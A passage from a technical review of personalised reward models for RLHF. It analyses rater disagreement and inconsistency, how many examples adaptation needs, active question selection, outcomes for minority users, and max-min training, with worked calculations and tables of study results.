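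### Do the raters disagree enough?

Adaptation can't help much if people mostly want the same thing. This may explain the small gains on Reddit TL;DR, where a majority vote already agrees 81% to 87% of the time with each of the five raters Dong and colleagues studied.

Their other figures allow a closer look. The raters were unanimous on 51% of comparisons, and at least 30% of them dissented on 27%. If all five judged every comparison, the remaining 22% must have split 4–1, and the 27% must have split 3–2. A fixed model that always sided with the majority would then be right for

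0.51 × 100% + 0.22 × 80% + 0.27 × 60% = 85%

of individual choices. Adaptation could add at most 15 points to that, even if the raters never contradicted themselves.

The 85% figure overstates how much the raters agree, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match the majority 69% of the time. Agreement between pairs of raters is a better measure, and it is about 75% when calculated from the same splits.

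Fixed models are some way below even that level. In *One Adapts to Any*, the fixed model was right about 68% of the time on Reddit TL;DR, so copying one other rater's choice might well have worked better. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of raters. On this dataset, a better model of what most people like may help as much as adapting to individuals.

Low disagreement among raters is a less convincing explanation for the results on PRISM. Its participants came from many countries, had no training in rating, and often disagreed even when they had asked nearly identical questions. A larger fixed model was no more accurate on the filtered data, which suggests that the remaining errors don't come from a weak base model. Yet both studies that tested a new method on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR found a smaller gain on PRISM.

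### How inconsistent raters limit accuracy

Raters who sometimes choose against their own preferences limit how accurate any model can be and make the difference between two models look smaller, as the previous section's calculation showed. If raters pick the response they prefer 80% of the time, no model can score above 80% on average.

Suppose that a fixed model correctly identifies people's real preferences in 75% of comparisons and an adaptive model does so in 80%. Their measured accuracies would be

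fixed: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

adaptive: 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 68%

The second term in each line covers cases where the model is wrong about the person's preference but the person happens to choose the response they like less. A real improvement of five points is measured as only three. In general, if raters choose their preferred response with probability q, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 2q − 1.

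So could inconsistent raters be hiding a large benefit from adaptation? The scores themselves put a limit on this. The best model in *One Adapts to Any* was right 65.2% of the time on PRISM, so q must be at least about 0.652. At that value, the measured gain of 1.0 points would correspond to a real gain of 3.3 points. But the adapted model would then already know everyone's preferences perfectly, with nothing left to learn. If q is 0.8, the real gain is only 1.7 points. The same calculation for Reddit TL;DR gives a real gain of at most 4.6 points, and 3.0 if q is 0.8. (This assumes that raters are equally reliable on every comparison.)

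The value of q is unknown for both datasets. Dong and colleagues leave the consistency of the Reddit TL;DR raters blank in their summary of the data. Those raters agreed 75% of the time, which is about how often people with identical tastes would agree if each chose the better summary 85% of the time. Most of the disagreement on Reddit TL;DR could therefore be inconsistency, which would leave an adaptive model very little to learn. Researchers could find out by asking the same people to judge some pairs twice.

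Inconsistency also affects the adaptation examples. If q is 0.8, a model adapted on three examples has a 49% chance of getting at least one with the preference reversed.

Personalized RewardBench shows that adaptive reward models can do poorly even when preferences are consistent. Its preferred responses follow from written criteria, so raters can't contradict themselves. When Ma and colleagues gave those criteria to a language model, it picked the right response 98% to 99% of the time, though it may have helped that the same model had written the responses. The adaptive reward models, which weren't given the criteria, averaged between about 50% and 69% because they couldn't infer each person's preferences.

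### Different prompts and few examples

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so what a model learns about a person may not apply to the next question. Someone's choices in a conversation about recipes may do little to predict which answer they'd prefer on abortion. The lack of overlap between raters' prompts also makes the shared features harder to learn. Rezk and colleagues point out that this is why PReF's starting procedure works less well on PRISM's real choices than on simulated ones.

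PRISM users also supplied little data. In *One Adapts to Any*, each new PRISM user had about six conversations, and only half of them were available for adaptation. Each new Reddit TL;DR user supplied 50 comparisons, all from the same task, choosing between two summaries. This difference may be why LoRe, which fits each user's weights from scratch, beat the fixed model on Reddit TL;DR but not on PRISM.

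A shortage of examples can't explain every result. The five Reddit TL;DR raters that Dong and colleagues studied had each made thousands of comparisons, and adaptive methods still did no better than the fixed model. Low disagreement between raters is a better explanation there. For PRISM, scarce data and varied prompts are both plausible explanations, and the existing tests can't show which is responsible because Reddit TL;DR differs from PRISM in both respects.

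Community Alignment, the dataset with deliberately varied responses, could help separate them because many of its participants answered the same prompts. Researchers could adapt a model to the same people twice, with the same number of examples each time, once using prompts many others had answered and once using prompts few others had. If accuracy were much higher with the shared prompts, the lack of overlap would be a large part of PRISM's problem.

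## How many examples does adaptation need?

Adaptive reward models usually need fewer examples to beat a fixed model than to reach a plateau, where further examples hardly raise accuracy. With simulated users, they have needed roughly 5 to 10 comparisons to beat a fixed model and 10 to 50 to plateau. There is less evidence from real people. One method beat a fixed model with three comparisons, while others improved slowly and showed no clear plateau.

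### Accuracy curves for simulated users

Barreto and colleagues measured the most detailed curve, using their simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes:

| Adaptation examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the reward-feature model | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The fixed model scored 62.6%, so adapting it with five comparisons gives a worse reward model than leaving it alone. The break-even point lies between 5 and 10 comparisons. Going from 10 to 50 adds about 7 points, and going from 50 to 90 adds only 1.3. The exact start of the plateau is unclear because the result with 30 comparisons has a 99% confidence interval of 69% to 84%. The steep rise between 5 and 10 is also odd, since each extra comparison usually helps less than the one before.

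The last 40 examples made little difference, so the model's remaining errors probably come from imperfect features or the short fitting procedure rather than a lack of examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a list of 14, such as wanting concise answers. After five answers from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a fixed model did. The researchers then used the adapted reward models to personalise a language model's responses, and a language-model judge compared these with the original responses. The table shows how often the judge preferred the personalised response.

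| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF gained little after 10 answers. Variational preference learning did as well with five but levelled off sooner. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

PReF may have needed fewer answers than Barreto and colleagues because its users were simpler. Each answer has two possible outcomes, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of user. Seven answers are enough in principle to tell 84 users apart, but 8,192 users require at least 13. A model can predict many choices without identifying the user exactly, but it can't learn much about 13 separate tastes from three comparisons. PReF may also have needed fewer answers because it selected its questions, while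 Barreto and colleagues drew theirs at random.

Group Preference Optimization beat the fixed model by nine points with 30 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user. When Dong and colleagues gave it between 30 and 300 comparisons from a user, it came close to a model trained on all of that user's data.

### Accuracy curves for real people

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena users with one to four past comparisons each. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The fixed model scored 67.2%, so P-GenRM needed three comparisons to outperform it.

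With one example, P-GenRM scored 7 points below a model that uses no information about the user, possibly because it overgeneralized from a single choice. A developer could avoid this by using that unpersonalized model for new users until they have made enough comparisons.

The plateau at three is less certain than the break-even point. It rests on one comparison, between three examples and four, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers also changed the number of examples used in training, so the results compare four differently trained models and don't show what would happen if a new user gave the final model only one example.

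*One Adapts to Any* compared four adaptive methods using different numbers of examples from new PRISM and Reddit TL;DR users. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples for all four, though LoRe, which fits each user's weights from scratch, improved noticeably only with larger numbers. Group Preference Optimization and variational preference learning outperformed LoRe when examples were scarce. Meta Reward Modeling, which starts from learned weights, was the most accurate throughout, and the paper describes its advantage as especially clear with very little feedback.

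LoRe beat the fixed model on Reddit TL;DR with 50 comparisons per person, though fewer might be enough. It did not beat the fixed model on PRISM, where about three conversations per person were available, so it would need more data there.

In the study of app screens by Peng and colleagues, eight answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Their method can hardly do worse than a fixed model, because with no answers it gives all earlier users equal weight. GPT-5.2, given the same kind of examples in its prompt, was right 59.1% of the time with no examples and got worse as the number increased. Peng and colleagues suggest that the examples may have distracted the model.

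### More weights need more examples

For ordinary logistic regression, there is a standard approximation for the cost of estimating weights from limited data. With K weights and n comparisons, the average loss on new comparisons exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about

excess loss ≈ K / 2n

The approximation assumes that n is much larger than K and that the model has the right form. The number of comparisons needed for a given excess loss is then proportional to the number of weights. To bring the excess down to 0.05, for instance, a model needs about 10 comparisons per weight. (Guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.)

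| Weights per user | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 32 | 320 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 |

The last row helps explain why refitting the 1,024 weights in the fixed model's last layer did almost nothing with 10 examples. But the reward-feature model, which has 32 weights, worked with 10 examples, far fewer than 320. One reason is that pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so rough weights can be good enough. The short fitting procedure also prevents extreme weights. Because the users differed in only 13 ways, the 32 features probably overlapped, leaving fewer than 32 separate things to learn.

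Shenfeld and colleagues use a more cautious result, which guarantees with high probability that the user's true weights lie within a certain region. The region's width is roughly proportional to K/√n, so doubling the number of weights (K) could require four times as many comparisons (n) to keep the same width. Four times is an upper limit, and the approximation above suggests that twice as many would normally be enough.

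Using fewer weights makes adaptation faster but limits how well the model can eventually describe a person. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, models with 32 or 128 features kept improving slightly as users supplied more examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six features, but each user had supplied 40 answers. With 400, more features might have helped, because the model could have estimated more weights accurately.

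### Inconsistent answers multiply the number needed

As the previous section showed, if a user chooses the response they prefer with probability q, differences in the data shrink to 2q − 1 times their original size. If q is 80%, a difference shrinks to 60% of its original size.

The random error in an estimate falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. To detect a difference that is 60% as large, the error must also fall to 60%, which takes 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons. In general, the number of examples grows by a factor of at least

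1 / (2q − 1)²

The factor is larger for pairs where a consistent user's choice would have been nearly certain, because those choices lose more of their information.

| Chance of choosing the preferred response | Minimum increase | 10 examples become | 30 examples become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.2 times | 12 | 37 |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 16 | 47 |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 28 | 83 |
| 70% | 6.3 times | 63 | 188 |

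Real people would therefore probably need more examples than the perfectly consistent simulated users in the curves. If Reddit TL;DR raters choose the summary they prefer 85% of the time, which would fit their rate of agreement, they would need at least twice as many.

Peng and colleagues showed 13 participants their earlier choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and asked for their reasons. The participants kept 92.7% of their choices, which suggests that most of this disagreement was not careless clicking. But seeing their earlier answers probably encouraged people to stand by them, so their choices may be less consistent than this figure implies.

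Some answers are also likely to be more reliable than others. Peng and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust each answer by the time the person takes to decide, the stated strength of the preference, and consistency across similar pairs. Their current method treats all answers as equally reliable.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Some comparisons provide much more information than others. If two responses are equally formal, choosing between them reveals nothing about whether the person prefers formal responses. A choice that the model can already predict also provides little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, for given feature differences, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of choosing the first response. A comparison that the model predicts with 90% confidence therefore provides 36% as much information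 as an evenly balanced one (0.09 versus 0.25).

Active selection uses this to choose each question in light of the user's earlier answers. PReF repeats four steps:

1. It fits the user's weights to the answers so far, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It calculates how much those answers have revealed about each combination of features, and stores this in a matrix, H.
3. It looks for the pair of responses whose score gap is most uncertain.
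4. It asks the user to choose, adds the answer to the data and returns to the first step.

The matrix in the second step is

H = λI + the sum, over past comparisons, of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

where Δ is the list of feature differences, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty about a possible new pair is proportional to

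√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ)

Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality, and λ is 1. The user first chooses the shorter of two responses that differ by 2 in brevity and are equally formal. The fitted weight on brevity is 0.52, and the entry for brevity in H rises from 1 to 1.77, while the entry for formality stays at 1. The uncertainty is now 1/√1.77, or 0.75, for a new pair that differs by 1 only in brevity, and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 only in formality. The next pair PReF shows the user therefore differs in formality.

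PReF can also have a language model write the two responses for the question. PReF finds the combination of features for which its estimate of the user's preference is most uncertain, then steers one response towards that combination and the other towards its opposite.

In a test with simulated users, PReF needed 15 actively selected questions to match the accuracy it reached with more than 40 random ones, a reduction of at least 60%. Similarly, selection halved the number of questions in Poddar and colleagues' control tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues also used 15 comparisons to adapt PReF to each real volunteer, but they didn't vary the number, so the volunteers' results don't show how many questions selection saved.

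Peng and colleagues instead select the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about which earlier users the new user resembles. For each possible question, their method predicts how likely each answer is, then calculates how each answer would change the weights on earlier users and how much uncertainty would remain. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Carla, the uncertainty starts at 1.58 bits, and either answer would reduce it to 1.40. A question that all three would answer the same way would leave it at 1.58, so the method would not select it.

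The study doesn't compare selected questions with random ones in its main results, so it gives no estimate of how many questions selection saves. Answers to eight selected questions improved accuracy only slightly, so better questions could have saved little effort in reaching the same result.

Active selection can't reveal a preference that the model can't represent. If no feature distinguishes a religious response from a secular one, the two may score the same on every feature. PReF would then calculate zero uncertainty about the pair and would not prioritize showing it to the user, even if the choice mattered greatly to them.

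Asking more questions also takes more of people's time. Peng and colleagues estimate that their eight comparisons take two to three minutes. At that pace, 30 would take about 8 to 11 minutes, and long text responses could take longer to compare than app screens. The researchers don't know how many comparisons people would complete in ordinary use. They mention YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick five artists, as an example of a short set-up.

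### Do minority users need more examples?

Minority users may need more examples if the model starts from the average user's preferences. Suppose most people prefer short answers, a minority prefers long ones, and everyone chooses the kind they prefer 90% of the time. One model starts with no built-in preference and predicts whichever kind the new user has chosen more often. Another starts from the average user, as if the new user had already chosen short answers seven times and long ones three times. The table shows how often each model would predict the user's next choice correctly.

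| Answers from the user | No initial opinion, either user | Average start, typical user | Average start, minority user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 90% | 57% |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Starting from the average preference gives the typical user good predictions immediately, but the minority user has to choose at least five long answers before the prediction changes. If the model starts with a neutral prediction, both users need the same number of examples, and the typical user at first gets worse predictions than from a fixed model.

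An adaptive model can still overtake a fixed one quickly for the minority user. The fixed model in this example always predicts a short answer, so it is right 10% of the time for the minority user and 90% for the typical one. An adaptive model that starts neutral beats it for the minority user after one example, but can never beat it for the typical user, because 90% is already the highest possible accuracy. A minority user may therefore need fewer examples than a typical user to benefit from adaptation, but more to reach the plateau if the model starts from the average.

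A better starting point would record how people differ as well as what they want on average. Suppose the model knows that 70% of people prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. After one long choice, the chance that the user belongs to the minority is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

The model would then change its prediction after one answer instead of five. It would need more evidence if there were many tastes to learn, or if the minority made up only 1% of the population.

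None of the accuracy curves above separates minority users from typical ones, so whether minority users need more examples hasn't been measured directly. The closest evidence is a test in *One Adapts to Any* that fixed the number of examples per user. For the 10% of new PRISM users whose preferences the model predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9% with meta-learning and 36.1% without it. This 1.8-point gain matched the average for all new users, so meta-learning doesn't appear to have helped typical users at the expense of this group.

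But the worst-predicted users aren't necessarily minority users. Some may have chosen inconsistently, and others may have had unusually difficult test comparisons. To measure how many examples minority users need, researchers could group PersonalLLM's simulated users by how often they agree with the majority, then plot the reward model's accuracy for each group against the number of adaptation examples.

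## Do the gains reach the users who disagree with the majority?

Adaptation can help minority users, but higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it did. In the clearest test, the method with the best average did worse for the minority user than three other methods. That user was simulated, and the tests on real people don't identify which participants are minority users.

### What an average can hide

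Suppose a developer has 90 typical users and 10 minority users, and is choosing between a fixed model and two adaptive ones:

| Model | Typical users | Minority users | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 65% | 45% | 63.0% |
| Adaptive, better for typical users | 67% | 35% | 63.8% |
| Adaptive, better for minority users | 65% | 53% | 63.8% |

Both adaptive models raise the average by 0.8 points, about as much as the best methods gain on PRISM. But one of them makes minority users 10 points worse off, and a developer who saw only the average couldn't tell which one.

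A fixed reward model can become less accurate for a smaller group of raters when a larger group outnumbers it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained fixed reward models on two groups of simulated P-SOUPS users with opposite preferences. With equal groups, accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy rose to 72%, while the second group's fell to 42%. The overall score, which weighted both groups equally, fell from 69% to 57%. Weighted by group size, it would have stayed at 69%.

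They also proved a lower limit on how far a single reward model must be from the one that suits a particular group:

distance between the models' parameters ≥ ε(1 − s) / 4D

Here, s is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's, and D is the maximum size of a response's features. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, the limit is nine times as high for the smaller group.

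### One minority user among eight

Of the eight simulated PersonalLLM users that Dong and colleagues studied, one agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time. Their accuracy scores for each user show how differently the methods treat this person:

| Method | Minority user | Average of the other seven | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 40% | 65% | 62% |
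| Fixed reward model trained on pooled choices | 35% | 77% | 72% |
| One reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% | 73% |
| Variational preference learning | 35% | 77% | 72% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 71% | 72% |
| A separate reward model for each user | 71% | 82% | 81% |
| One reward model with a learned vector for each user | 57% | 88% | 84% |

Training the fixed model on pooled choices raised average accuracy by 10 points but made the minority user worse off. Replacing separate models with one jointly trained model raised the average by another 3 points, but the minority user's accuracy fell from 71% to 57%.

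A developer would do better than 57% by reversing the fixed model's predictions, because that model is wrong about this user 65% of the time.

Group Preference Optimization had the same average accuracy as the fixed model but was right about the minority user more than twice as often. But it scored below 50% for two of the other users, so it isn't reliably better for individuals. Variational preference learning had exactly the same scores as the fixed model for all eight users. Either it learned nothing about individuals in this test, or the published table contains a copying error.

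The averages for separate and joint models are a few points lower than those Dong and colleagues report for their largest training sets, so they probably come from smaller sets. More data might narrow the gap for the minority user. The results also cover only one such user, whose choices are perfectly consistent and who disagrees with the majority far more often than any of the Reddit TL;DR raters Dong and colleagues studied.

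### How sharing data can pull a user towards the majority

A separate reward model only has to predict one person's choices, whereas a jointly trained model has parameters that affect everyone, and training adjusts them to reduce the total loss. Suppose a change would lower the loss by 0.02 for each of seven typical users and raise it by 0.10 for the minority user. The total would fall by 7 × 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.04, so training would favour the change.

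The method that learns a vector for each user has a second source of pressure toward the majority's preferences, because it predicts each choice with a generic vector as well as the user's own. The generic vector is the same for every user, so this part of the training pushes the shared network to score responses as the majority would. A minority user's own vector then has to counteract that preference before it can represent a different one.

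The same pressure helps typical users, because other people's choices are good evidence about their own. The jointly trained model beat the separate models for six of the seven other users, by 3 to 15 points. How much a person gains from joint training therefore depends on how closely others resemble them.

Training on everyone's data doesn't always hurt a minority user, though. Group Preference Optimization does this too, and it had the highest accuracy for this user. It also takes the user's own comparisons as input, which may help. The experiment didn't isolate the cause of the jointly trained model's weaker result, so the two sources of pressure are only a plausible explanation.

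### Giving hard-to-predict users more weight

One remedy is to make training pay more attention to people whom the model predicts badly. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, does this with its robust personalization objective. After adapting to each training rater in a batch, it measures the rater's loss L on their other comparisons and multiplies it by

weight = σ((L − τ) / γ)

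The threshold τ separates the hardest users in the batch from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, each batch had two raters, τ was their median loss and γ was 0.5. If the two raters' losses are 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and their weights are 0.40 and 0.60, so the rater with the higher loss counts one and a half times as much. With γ = 0.1, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88.

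The paper measures accuracy on PRISM with and without this objective, for all users and for the ones whom the model predicted worst:

| Users and method | All | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training, with the objective | 64.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Seen in training, without it | 64.5% | 37.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| New users, with the objective | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
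| New users, without it | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |

Among users seen in training, the worst-predicted tenth gained 0.4 points, compared with an average of 0.3 for the whole group. Among new users, the worst tenth gained 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the whole group. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between random splits, which was 0.8 to 1.3 points for the worst tenth. The objective may make the model slightly better for everybody, but there is little sign that it closes the gap between the worst-predicted users and the rest.

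Focusing more narrowly on the hardest users didn't work better. In tests with batches of eight, *One Adapts to Any* set the threshold to single out the hardest 10%, 20% or 50% of each batch. The 10% setting gave the lowest accuracy, both on average and for the hardest tenth and fifth of users. The paper attributes this to less stable training. A model that concentrates on very few people also learns its shared features from less data.

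### How much of the low score is chance?

Chance could explain an accuracy of 38% for the worst tenth of users, even though guessing would give 50%. This group is chosen for its low measured scores, and with short tests many of its members will have been unlucky. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each test had seven comparisons, the worst tenth would average about 34%. The same users would be expected to average 65% on a new test.

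The result depends heavily on how many test comparisons each person has:

| Test comparisons per user | Score of the worst tenth if everyone's true accuracy is 65% |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 21% |
| 7 | 34% |
| 11 | 40% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 1,875 | 63% |

*One Adapts to Any* tested each PRISM user on about three conversations but doesn't report the number of comparisons. Bose and colleagues, whose set-up it follows, had about four examples per person in the half they used for fitting. If the test half were also that small, chance alone would push the worst tenth of users down to 21%, and any real differences between users would push it lower. The observed figure is much higher, at 37.9%, so the tests probably had more examples per user.

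They could easily have been, because one conversation can supply several comparisons. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns and that participants rated up to four responses in the opening turn, which gives up to six pairs. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* paired all the responses at every turn and had a median of 22 comparisons per person after filtering. With half of those, 11, used for testing, chance alone would produce a score of 40%, close to the observed figure.

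With 20 comparisons, chance would account for a fall to 46%, leaving about 8 points for real differences between people. Even 8 points would overstate those differences, because comparisons from the same turn aren't independent. If a model badly misjudges one of four responses, it can get three of the six pairs wrong. So chance may explain most of the gap between the worst tenth and the average, and the 37.9% isn't good evidence that the model gets a tenth of users' preferences backwards.

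Reddit TL;DR averages about 1,875 test comparisons per person, so chance should matter much less. *One Adapts to Any* reports that Meta Reward Modeling also beat the other methods for the worst-predicted users there, which is better evidence than the PRISM result. But each group had only 20 raters, so the worst tenth is two people. The dataset also includes anyone with at least 50 comparisons, and a rater near that minimum would have only about 25 for testing.

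Researchers could largely remove this problem by splitting each person's test comparisons in two. They would use one half to find the users with the lowest accuracy and the other to measure those users' accuracy.

### Hard to predict doesn't mean in a minority

The worst-predicted users may simply be inconsistent. *One Adapts to Any* describes them as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". A minority user who always prefers long answers might be easy to predict once the model has seen a few of their choices, but someone who picks at random can't be predicted.

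The robust objective doesn't distinguish people with unusual preferences from people who choose at random. No model can achieve an expected loss below 0.69 for someone who chooses at random, so that person will often be the harder of two raters to predict and get extra weight. Training can reduce that person's loss only by making the model less confident about their choices, which doesn't help it learn unusual preferences.

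The two are difficult to tell apart in PRISM because there is usually no majority vote to compare a participant's choices with. Community Alignment would be more suitable because its participants share prompts. Researchers could find the participants who often disagree with the others, check whether their disagreement is consistent, and measure an adapted model's accuracy for them.

### Sorting users into a majority and a minority

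A developer can train separate models for a majority and a minority instead of weighting individuals, and the groups don't need to be labelled in advance. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) tested this on 1,300 emotional-support conversations. The people seeking help had regularly rated their supporters' messages from 1 to 5, and the models had to predict whether a rating would be high (4 or 5) or low.

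The method uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to whichever of two language models better predicts the text of that user's dialogues.
2. It trains each model further on the users assigned to it.

The researchers counted users as a minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were high, which applied to 18.6% of the conversations. In one version, clustering raised the minority's weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.37 to 0.70 and the majority's from 0.85 to 0.87. These figures come from the best training round on the validation data, so they are probably optimistic.

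The minority gained far more than the majority, but perhaps not because the model had learned their preferences. After clustering, the minority's F1 score rose from 0.29 to 0.80 on low ratings and fell from 0.53 to 0.46 on high ones, while the majority's fell from 0.21 to 0.08 on low ratings. Each group's model had become better at predicting that group's usual rating and worse at predicting exceptions.

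The definition of the minority also separates harsh raters from generous ones, regardless of their preferences. Both groups gave high ratings more often to messages offering emotional support than to those offering information or advice (94% versus 91% in the majority, and 44% versus 33% in the minority). Someone who gives lower scores but ranks responses in the same order as everyone else isn't a minority user in the sense used for reward models, because their comparisons would agree with the majority's.

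Two groups may also be too few. When Fu and colleagues divided the minority into smaller clusters, some clusters of four or five users scored 0.34 or below, while others had perfect scores. Scores for so few people are noisy, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model some minority subgroups well.

### When everyone must get the same response

Even a perfect personal reward model can't give everyone what they want when there has to be a single response. A school that uses a language model to write to all parents has to choose one letter, and a city has to choose one official summary of a public consultation. A reward model could correctly predict every person's preference in the 70/30 population from earlier sections, but if the developer chose the response by majority vote, A would still win.

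Chakraborty and colleagues object to learning a separate reward model for each group and stopping there, because they want a single language model that serves everyone without favouring the majority. Personal reward models are still useful for this, since they can estimate how much each group would like a response. But somebody has to decide how to combine those estimates fairly, and more accurate predictions don't settle that.

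### Max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues combine them with an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well it serves the worst-off group. The aim is to find the language model that maximises

(the lowest of the groups' average rewards) − β × (drift from the starting model)

The method first learns the groups by expectation–maximisation, which assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. Then, during reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. If a different group becomes the worst off, training switches to that group.

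In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test used Tulu 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and pairs of P-SOUPS groups with opposite preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's:

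| Disagreement | Group | Fixed reward, equal groups | Fixed reward, 10:1 | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Larger | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Expertise | Smaller | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Informativeness | Larger | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Informativeness | Smaller | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Style | Larger | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| Style | Smaller | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

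Compared with a fixed reward model trained on the 10:1 data, max-min training raised the win rate of the smaller group in that data by 10 to 15 points, and the larger group lost nothing. The largest loss in any comparison for a group that was larger in the 10:1 data was about 1 point, against a fixed model trained on a 2:1 mixture.

The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Max-min training also seems to have had a data advantage, because the researchers describe learning its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group. The smaller group's gains shrink to between 2 and 8 points when max-min training is compared with the fixed model with equal groups. In the clustering test, the procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but it might not reliably find a group that supplied only one rater in eleven.

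These win rates also can't fully measure how much the larger group loses from max-min training. Both groups can prefer the trained model to the original if its responses are better in general. It would be fairer to compare the max-min model with a language model trained for the larger group alone.

The 70/30 population, in which each group chooses its preferred response 90% of the time, shows how large the cost could be. Suppose that there may also be a compromise, C, which would satisfy 62% of the people in each group:

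| Strategy | Larger group satisfied | Smaller group satisfied | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Max-min with only A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min with A, B and C | 62% | 62% | 62% |

If only A and B are available, max-min training can do no better than to give each half the time, and the larger group loses 40 points. A good compromise response reduces that loss to 28 points and the overall loss to 4. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the language model can write a response that both groups find acceptable. When everyone must receive the same text, the model can't alternate between A and B.

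Max-min training also ignores group size. If the smaller group made up 1% of the population instead of 30%, it would still give A and B equally often, and overall satisfaction would fall from 89% to 50%. Some people would accept that drop to protect a group from serious harm, but few would for a disagreement about writing style.

Max-min training also has to compare rewards between groups to decide which group is worst off, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no common scale. If one group's rewards all happened to be 10 higher, training might never treat that group as the worst off. Each reward could be replaced with the probability that the group would prefer the response to a standard alternative. This would remove the problem, but it would leave out how strongly each group feels.

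## Does a better personal reward model change what the assistant says, and at what cost?

A personal reward model can change what an assistant writes, but a more accurate one doesn't reliably lead to better text. In two studies, real people preferred personalised responses about two-thirds of the time. In the most detailed test of how accuracy affects the text, reward models with very different accuracy led to almost equally good text. Showing the language model a user's past examples worked better than using any of these reward models, if the language model was large enough.

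### Three ways to use a personal reward model

With best-of-n, the personal reward model picks one of the assistant's n responses, so it can pick a suitable one only if there is one among them. If 5% of the assistant's responses would suit a user, a set of four includes a suitable response 19% of the time, and a set of 40 does so 87% of the time.

Guided decoding applies the reward model while the language model is writing. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the procedure picks the one with the highest

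score = log π(token | text so far) + λ × r(token | text so far)

where π is the language model's probability, r is the personal reward and λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the language model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 30%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.51 and −0.20, so the response begins with "Sorry". With λ = 0.5, they are −0.51 and −0.70, and it begins with "Unfortunately", as it would have without the reward.

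A developer can also fine-tune the language model against the personal reward, as in ordinary RLHF. Rezk and colleagues consider it infeasible to do this separately for a realistic number of users, because reinforcement learning is unstable and takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives. Fine-tuning a single language model that receives each user's weights or examples as input takes less computation. Barreto and colleagues note that methods already exist for building a model that performs well for any set of weights on known features.

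| Method | Stored for each user | Extra work for each response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | A short list of weights | Writing and scoring n responses |
| Guided decoding | A short list of weights | Scoring several candidate tokens at every step |
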